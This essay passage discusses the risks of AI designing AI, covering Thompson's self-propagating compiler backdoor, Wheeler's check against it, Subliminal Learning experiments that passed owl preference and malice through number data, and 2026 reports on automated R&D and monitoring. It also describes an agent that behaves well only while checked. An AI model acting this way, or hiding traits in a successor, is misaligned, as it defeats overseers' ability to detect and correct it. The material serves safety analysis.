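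For the shopkeeper, this would mean asking a development service to build a refund service. The refund service would have a small budget and no plans beyond the current complaint. The development service could predict that people would disapprove of turning away the customer who had been in hospital, and design the refund service to read letters. The shopkeeper's control would come from stating the goal, the narrowness of the task, and being able to replace the service.

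Drexler looked back at the report after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and thought much of it had held up. Companies were selling language models as services and using them to produce training data for other models, and the models could predict human approval fairly well. Other developments had weakened the argument. A single language model could perform a wide range of tasks, which undercut the claim that one general system would be too complicated to build, and general agents looked easier to make than Drexler had thought. Language models can also imitate all kinds of people, so someone could prompt one to act as a dangerous agent. Drexler still knew of no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable system of specialised ones.

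The weak point is the step in which the development service works out what people want. In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), John Wentworth argues that this step is the central problem of alignment, the field that tries to make AI do what people intend. Wentworth imagines a computer that models the physical world perfectly. It could predict every vibration of the air when someone says "cat" and still have no concept of a cat. People describe what they want in terms of cats, trees and other people, so someone or something has to translate. Early programmers did this translation by hand when they wrote assembly code.

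Before an AI can do the translating, someone must convey to it that they want it to translate. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to a Korean speaker who doesn't know that a lesson is taking place. Pointing at trees and saying "tree" achieves nothing until the pupil understands "please learn this language". The rest is comparatively easy after that, so the problem shrinks to conveying that one request. The teacher can't leave the pupil to translate the request, because a pupil who hasn't understood it doesn't know there is anything to translate.

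Language models have made part of this argument less pressing. They learned from human writing, they plainly have some concept of a kettle, and most would answer that the hospital patient deserves a refund. Wentworth expected that an AI might form high-level concepts, but argued that these would help only as far as they matched human ones. The match now seems good enough for most complaints. The difficulty is that an agent might learn a rule that only nearly matches the intended one. For example, it might learn to make the refunds that the shopkeeper wouldn't object to on seeing them, instead of the refunds that the shopkeeper would make. Both rules produce the same decisions while the shopkeeper checks every refund. They produce different decisions when the shopkeeper stops checking, which is when delegation was supposed to become useful.

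In the comments on the essay, the writer of an alignment newsletter preferred the more practical approach of making sure people can undo what the AI does, making it act slowly, and extending trust from easily checked tasks to harder ones. This might remove 95% of the problems. Wentworth replied that waiting for a human to double-check is expensive, and that the remaining 5% are rare cases that checking is unlikely to reveal.

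The practical approach seems right for refunds, because the shop can recover from a wrong decision and the gate limits how much a series of them can cost. It is less convincing for an agent that designs other agents. If a development service gets "fairly" slightly wrong, it may build that error into the refund agents of a thousand shops before anyone has seen enough odd cases to recognise a pattern.

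Chlipala, who favours formal specifications for ordinary software, is wary of using them for human values. People are like an old, complicated computer system that nobody designed to be understood, and engineers who verify software try hard to keep such systems out of their specifications. The trouble is that concerns interact, so a proof about a specification with *N* separate concerns may have to deal with every pair, or *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs in all. Ten considerations about refunds, such as hardship, lateness and repeated returns, make 45 pairs, and a hundred about human life in general would make 4,950.

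Chlipala hopes to avoid this by finding a top-level specification that doesn't mention people at all. An AI could still build detailed models of people, but they would be internal parts of the system, and the proof about the whole system would expose any mistake in them that mattered, as it does for a sorting function. That doesn't help the shopkeeper, because fair treatment of customers is the goal itself and no larger specification contains it. Whether such a specification exists for AI in general is an open question, and anyone who proposed one would have to persuade other people that it gave them what they wanted, which brings human values back in.

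### A compiler that corrupts its successors

People who delegate the design of AI to AI also assume that each builder puts only what it appears to put into its successor. Compiler writers have known since 1984 that this assumption can be wrong. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how to hide a flaw in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading source code.

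Compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's attack exploits this:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Add a second change, so that when it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this source once and install the resulting compiler.
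4. Restore the original, innocent source.

From then on, the source code of both the password program and the compiler is clean. But anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed version, which puts the flaw back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

David Wheeler worked out a check, which he called diverse double-compiling and described in full in a dissertation of 2009. It needs a second compiler from a different origin. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler, and write *c*(*X*, *s*) for the program that results when compiler *X* compiles *s*. Wheeler's method is to compute

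*Y* = *c*(*c*(*T*, *s*), *s*)

and compare *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

The inner step uses *T* to compile *s*, *A*'s source. The result won't look like *A*, because *T* generates different machine code. But if *A* is also a faithful translation of *s*, the two should behave the same way and so produce identical files when each compiles *s*. *A* produces itself when it compiles *s*, so *Y* = *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's flaw and *T* doesn't, the flaw never gets into *Y*, and the two files differ. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, whose corruption it detected.

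The second compiler can be slow and have bugs, as long as the bugs don't affect this job and it doesn't contain the same hidden flaw. The compiler under test must also be deterministic. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*, so somebody still has to read *s*.

An AI that builds AI can reproduce Thompson's problem. Suppose a model with an unwanted trait writes the training data and much of the code for its successor. If the trait gets into the successor without showing in the data, people who inspect the data will approve it, and the successor can pass the trait on to the next model.

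Wheeler's check doesn't carry over so easily. It relies on two honest compilers leading to the same file. Two honest models, asked to prepare training data for a successor, would prepare different data and so produce different successors, so a difference between the successors wouldn't indicate that either model was at fault. If a company could make training repeatable, it could still repeat a run on separate machines with the same data and compare the weights. That would detect tampering during the run, but not a trait that was already in the data.

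### Traits that pass through training data

Experiments have shown that a model's traits can pass to another model through training data that has no visible connection with them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

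The researchers repeated the experiment with a model made malicious by training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to innocent questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of an ordinary model. Asking other models to look for signs of the trait in the data didn't work reliably.

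Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. A simplified version goes as follows. A teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. For any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that lists how much each output changes with each weight. Now the student takes one small training step to bring its output on that input closer to the teacher's. With the usual squared error, the step is a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To find out whether it points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

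*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or, if the teacher's change had no effect on that output, doesn't move along *d* at all. This holds whatever the input is about, so imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the weights that also produce the teacher's preference for owls.

If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and the argument fails. This fits the experiments, in which traits generally didn't pass between models of different origins. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point.

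This limits the danger, because a company that trains a new model from fresh random weights breaks the link. A model that writes unfair refund decisions into the training data will still teach unfairness openly. The hidden route matters most for the many versions that a company derives from one base model. Part of Wheeler's idea still applies there, because using a model of a different origin to write the data removes this way of passing on a trait, much as his second compiler lacks the flaw in the first. But people can't get certainty by comparing two files, as Wheeler could. They have to test the successor for the traits they are worried about, and any test that didn't happen to try the secret password would have missed Thompson's flaw.

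### How much design work has already moved

People who study the automation of AI research disagree about what it means for control. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where some participants expected automation to speed up progress sharply and leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Since then, two leading companies have published figures on their own work.

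Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components were automated. People were still involved. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people handed only 11.9% of code changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April, and contributed to the rest. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training. DeepMind's internal measure of progress had risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

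By the end of November, the company's chief was describing a faster change. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with the recent leap in the company's models and promised that Google would keep human oversight of the process. This interview is weaker evidence than a report with figures, but it is more recent.

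Anthropic has gone further in handing work to AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale the company used in August to rate its research and development tasks. At one level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at one of these levels or above. None was fully autonomous. Advocates of the compiler analogy describe something close to "leads", so on these figures about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development already works this way.

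The figures depend on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and documents from July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy assigned the levels.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined how the use of AI affects the pace of research at Anthropic. It had access to the company's internal data and staff for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.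 It gave little weight to the staff's estimate that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

METR found that researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but it also said "there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. McCandlish also defended the company's decision to remove a lot of the evidence from the published report, saying the evidence would help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of this.

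The people who direct this work can't watch most of it. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week, and sent the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. The staff who had set the agents their tasks presumably noticed other problems in the results.
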